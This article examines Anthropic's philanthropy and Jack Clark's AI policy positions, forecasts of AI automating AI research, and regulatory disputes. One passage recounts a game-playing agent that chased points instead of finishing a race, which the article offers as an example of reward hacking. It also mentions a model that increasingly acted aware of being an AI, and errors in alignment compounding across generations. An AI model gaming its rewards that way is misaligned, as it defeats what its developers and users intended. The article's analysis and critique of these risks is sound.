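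In an interview with Fortune (2026) about Claude Corps, Daniela Amodei said philanthropy is built into the way the founders believe the company should be run. She hoped others, public or private, would build on the idea. Anthropic has also ruled out using the Fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, and says it keeps activities with commercial value outside the Fund. These rules address the most obvious abuses, but charitable giving can also win a company goodwill. Anthropic's $50 million for the Bay Area began with $500,000 for recipients including a food bank, a homeless shelter and the San Francisco firefighters' toy program, which are good causes and also popular in the company's home city.

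The employee match is the hardest part to explain as public relations, because it would be an extravagant way to get good press. It could cost more than 550 million shares, about 3% of the company, and the employees decide who benefits. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the cost already appears in the company's accounts as a non-cash expense. The match does have a business use, since it helps Anthropic recruit and keep people who want to give their money away.

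## What does Jack Clark do in AI policy, and what does he argue?

Jack Clark runs the Anthropic Institute, the part of the company that studies AI's effects on society and publishes the results. He argues in speeches, interviews and his newsletter that governments should regulate companies like Anthropic more tightly.

### From technology journalist to head of public benefit

Clark studied English literature and became a technology journalist, writing about data centers, supercomputers and neural networks for publications including The Register and BusinessWeek. He left journalism in 2016 to join OpenAI, where he became policy director. After cofounding Anthropic, he was its head of policy until March 2026, when the company created the Institute and put him in charge of it as head of public benefit.

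The Institute started with about 30 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. They came from three existing teams that test the limits of Anthropic's models, study how people use AI, and track its effects on jobs. Anthropic says the Institute exists to tell the world what the company learns from building advanced AI, since much of that information is available only to AI developers. Its early hires included the economist Anton Korinek and Matt Botvinick, a former Google DeepMind research director who leads work on AI and the rule of law. It published a research agenda in May and, in June, a long paper on AI that improves itself.

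Clark no longer runs Anthropic's lobbying. In March the company gave that job to Sarah Heck, who had worked at Stripe and the White House National Security Council. But he still tries to influence lawmakers. When the June paper came out, he said he wanted them to know about self-improving AI before they began hearing about it in earnest, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

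### The newsletter

Clark has written Import AI, a roughly weekly newsletter, for about ten years. In a typical issue, he summarizes several new research papers, explains why each one matters, and ends with a very short science fiction story. More than 100,000 people read it each week, according to *Commissioner — Jack Clark*, a profile from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. Clark sits on the agency's AI commission.

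Some issues include longer essays, such as one in *Import AI 410* about people who go into AI policy because they believe powerful AI could end the world. Clark also tries out arguments in the newsletter before the company adopts them. In May 2026 he argued there that AI could soon automate AI research, because most of that research is patient engineering, and quoted Thomas Edison's remark that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration. The Institute's paper a month later made the same argument with the same quotation.

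### What should governments know?

Clark's oldest policy position is that governments should measure AI for themselves. OpenAI's 2019 paper on its GPT-2 model recommended that governments monitor the technology's effects more systematically, and Clark and the researcher Jess Whittlestone developed the idea in a 2021 paper. A government that can't test AI systems has to rely on what companies tell it, and it may learn of a problem only after it has caused harm.

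He also wants the law to make companies disclose more. In an interview with Bhatt, in *Bangkok*, he said companies should have to reveal how they test their systems for safety, prevent theft of the technology, and stop it from breaking out and creating security problems elsewhere. Once regulators can connect what happens in the world to what particular companies did, they can write narrow rules against the bad practices. He thinks countries could agree on this quickly, because disclosure requires little expertise from regulators and several countries already have AI security institutes that could work together on tests.

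Clark favors starting with disclosure partly because he thinks governments rarely give back powers, so it is dangerous to grant them on the basis of imagined future risks. "Policy is a ratchet and things tend to accrete over time", he wrote in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog.

By October 2026, Clark was calling for stronger regulation. On 16 October he told a panel in Bangkok that leaving AI companies without robust legislation was like letting a race car loose at night without brakes, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Co-Founder Renews Call For Robust Regulation of Frontier AI* (2026). The next day, in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's annual meetings, he called for deliberately pacing AI development and for "unusual and serious rules" for AI and the companies building it, but did not say what the rules should be.

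### Chips for China

Clark wants the United States to restrict exports of advanced AI chips to China. In June 2025 he made this case to the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party and also asked for more government testing of AI models. He argues that powerful AI will matter for national security, that building it takes enormous computing power, and that the United States and its allies are further ahead in chips than in any other part of the supply chain.

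This position is in tension with his hopes for international agreement. The restrictions may give American companies enough of a lead to slow down safely, but they give China a reason to distrust any American proposal for a joint slowdown. They also help Anthropic's business by holding back Chinese companies whose cheaper models compete with Claude.

### Will AI soon do AI research?

In May 2026 Clark put the chance that an AI system could train its own successor, with no human involvement, at about 60% by the end of 2028 and 30% by the end of 2027. He based the forecast in *Import AI 455* (2026) mostly on public test results:

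| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixing real software problems (SWE-Bench) | about 2%, late 2023 | 93.9%, spring 2026 |
| Reproducing published research from its code (CORE-Bench) | 21.5%, September 2024 | 95.5%, December 2025 |
| Machine learning competitions (MLE-Bench) | 16.9%, October 2024 | 64.4%, February 2026 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes half the time (METR) | 30 seconds, 2022 | about 12 hours, 2026 |

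Clark conceded that AI had not yet produced radical new ideas, but he doubted it needed to, because researchers mostly take a system that works, make it bigger, see what breaks and fix it. He kept the 2027 figure at 30% because he thought some creativity was still necessary. He wrote that if full automation hasn't happened by the end of 2028, that will probably reveal a fundamental deficiency in current methods.

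The forecast is useful because it can be proved wrong by a fixed date. The evidence is weaker for research than for engineering, because most of the tests in the table have a clear right answer or score. On a harder test, in which AI systems had to improve small language models, the best systems scored 25% to 28%, while human researchers scored 51%.

His main worry about automation is that small errors would compound. If a method for keeping AI's goals in line with human intentions is 99.9% accurate in each generation, it is about 95% accurate after 50 generations and about 61% after 500. This assumes nothing corrects the errors.

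*When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Clark wrote for the Institute, added figures from inside Anthropic. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, and a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark say the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the amount of code, not its quality.

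They also tested Claude's judgment by asking models what to do next at 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the human's 64% of the time. But at 127 other moments, when the human had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The first result is therefore not good evidence that Claude has better judgment than researchers.

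The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick saw "some marketing" in the paper along with sincere beliefs, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Investors would welcome an account of a product so good that it speeds up its own development.

Events since May have mostly supported Clark's prediction. In the autumn he reported that one researcher at the startup Mirendil had trained a decent coding model in three and a half months for under $10 million, work he thought would have taken a team of ten or more a year earlier. A person still ran the project, and the model was not among the best, so the result falls short of what he predicted. AI systems have also begun to show the creativity he found missing in May. In *Import AI 480* he described how one proved a conjecture about quantum computing that had been open since 2008. He told the IMF audience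 that the "singularity" had begun, by which he means that science and technology are advancing faster than people can make sense of them.

His view of AI's effect on the economy has changed even more. Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact* (2025) introduced him as relatively bearish on growth from AI. In the IMF lecture, he cited Anthropic modeling in which US output could reach $44 trillion by 2030, more than 40% above its 2025 level, if AI can do a broad range of tasks and spreads quickly.

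### Could anyone slow it down?

In their June paper, Favaro and Clark say they want the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development. They expect Anthropic would slow or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. Fortune reported the paper as a call for a global pause, which is more than they asked for, under the headline *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026).

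That condition is hard to meet because laboratories in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, and each would need to check that the others had stopped. A company can hide a training run far more easily than a country can hide a missile silo, and whoever cheats may take the lead. Arms control treaties solved similar problems, but that took decades. In a September interview with Inskeep and Al-Waheidi (2026), Clark called slowing AI a "collective action problem", a situation in which everyone might gain from restraint but nobody wants to go first.

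Anthropic could pause immediately on its own, but Favaro and Clark argue that this would only change which laboratory is in front. Although they may be right, every leading laboratory can say the same, and if they all do, none will ever pause. Much therefore depends on whether the Institute helps build the verification methods it has promised to work on.

### "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear"

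Clark's best-known essay, published in *Import AI 431* on 13 October 2025, began as a speech at a conference in Berkeley. He compares humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds only clothes on a chair. With AI, Clark says, we turn on the light and find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

The optimism in the title is Clark's expectation that AI will keep advancing quickly. For a decade he has watched AI systems gain new abilities as companies used more computing power, and he sees no technical obstacle to that continuing. The fear is that people are growing systems they do not fully understand, whose goals may differ from ours.

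His oldest evidence is an AI agent that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing video game, which he and Dario Amodei described in 2016. Because the training rewarded points, the agent ignored the finish line and kept circling to hit the same targets, repeatedly setting the boat on fire. Clark argues that a language model trained to be helpful has the same problem, because its trainers can reward only an imperfect measure of helpfulness. His newer evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 more often acted as though it was aware of being an AI system, and that AI tools had begun to write parts of the code used to build their successors.

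The boat example shows that a system can do exactly what its training rewards and still not do what its makers wanted, but it doesn't show how often this happens in language models or how much harm it would cause. Clark also goes beyond his evidence when he says that a system helping to design its successor will "surely eventually" think for itself about how it wants to be designed. But he says his policy views would be the same if the apparent self-awareness were only an imitation of human behavior, since nobody can fully explain or predict it either way.

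Clark's policy proposals are surprisingly mild, with no licensing system or limit on the size of models. He asks AI developers to listen more to workers, religious leaders and the wider public, and asks the public to make demands of the companies. He says people who are anxious about jobs should "force us to share economic data", and those worried about mental health or misbehaving AI should force companies to monitor those problems and publish what they find.

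Clark expects some kind of crisis and says that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things". He wants disclosure rules in place before then, so that the response is based on good information. A suspicious reader could take this as a plan to use fear to win stronger regulation.

### Is Anthropic using fear to hurt its competitors?

David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, read it that way. The day after the essay appeared, he replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture is when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Sacks also blamed the company for a "frenzy" of state laws that he said was damaging startups.

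Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Dario Amodei published a rebuttal a week later and presented his views as close to Vice President JD Vance's, and that LinkedIn's cofounder Reid Hoffman defended the company.

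The charge is a poor fit for the main state law that Anthropic had backed. California's SB 53, which passed in September 2025, covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, far more than a typical startup can afford. Those developers must publish safety information about new models and report serious incidents. The heaviest duty, to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, applies only to those with revenue above $500 million a year, which include Anthropic.

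The law still costs Anthropic less than it might cost some others, because the company was already publishing a safety plan and reports on its models. A developer crossing the thresholds for the first time has to create these from scratch. This gives Anthropic a small advantage over other large developers and companies about to become large. Sacks has a stronger argument about the number of state laws, since small companies can least afford to follow many different sets of rules. Anthropic says it would prefer a single federal standard, but it opposed a 2025 proposal to block state AI laws for ten years without setting a federal standard.

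Other critics think Anthropic asks for too little. When California considered a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, Anthropic asked legislators to remove the state's power to enforce safety standards before any harm had occurred. After legislators weakened the bill, the company said its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks but did not fully endorse it. The governor vetoed the bill. In June 2025 Clark complained that New York's RAISE Act could impose large fines on smaller companies for minor violations. State Senator Andrew Gounardes, one of its sponsors, replied that he had designed the bill to exclude small companies.

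These complaints are hard to reconcile with Sacks's account, because a company trying to burden small rivals would be unlikely to object on their behalf. But they are consistent with a company supporting regulation only if it resembles what the company already does.

### Political money

Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a political group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. A rival network called Leading the Future, whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had raised more than $100 million to promote lighter regulation.

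The $40 million is company money, not a gift from Clark or the other founders. Federal candidates have to name anyone who gives them more than $200, so the public can look up any founder's personal donations to them. Nonprofits like Public First Action generally don't have to name their donors, so a founder could give to one without the public finding out.

### Can a billionaire shareholder lead work on the public good?

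Clark's Anthropic shares were worth about $20 billion at the offer price, so even if he gives away 80% of them, he will keep about $4 billion worth at that price. This is a reason to be careful with his forecasts, because someone who believes that AI will soon do the work of AI researchers will pay more for shares in a company that makes it. His stake doesn't obviously explain his calls for regulation, which could slow the company down.

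Some of his advice to governments also suits Anthropic. He told the IMF audience that he had spent ten years urging governments to build electricity supply and data centers, which AI companies badly need. In the interview with Bhatt, he suggested that poor countries fund job placements for graduates and gave Anthropic's Claude Corps as an example. But he also said that if he were finance minister of such a country, he would spend money on measuring how AI was changing the labor market rather than on expensive power plants or data centers.

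The conflict could do more harm through what the Institute leaves out. If its economists found that Claude was destroying jobs faster than expected, Clark would have to decide how prominently to publish a result that might cost him billions. Anthropic's public benefit charter and the Long-Term Benefit Trust govern the company as a whole and have little direct bearing on such a decision. When Anthropic announced the Institute, it promised candid reporting but didn't mention an outside board or a right to publish without the company's approval. Separating the Institute from the lobbying team helps a little.

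Outsiders can check the public test results behind Clark's May forecast but not the internal figures in the June paper. If the disclosure laws he wants covered such data, outsiders could check those figures too.

Clark has acknowledged part of the problem. Introducing the IMF lecture in *Import AI 477* (2026), he described himself as both a narrator of what is happening in AI and one of the people causing it, and said he was trying to be clear about his "own culpability". The published text of the lecture mentions that he cofounded Anthropic, but not that he owns shares in it. Nine days later, the company's prospectus showed how many shares he owned.
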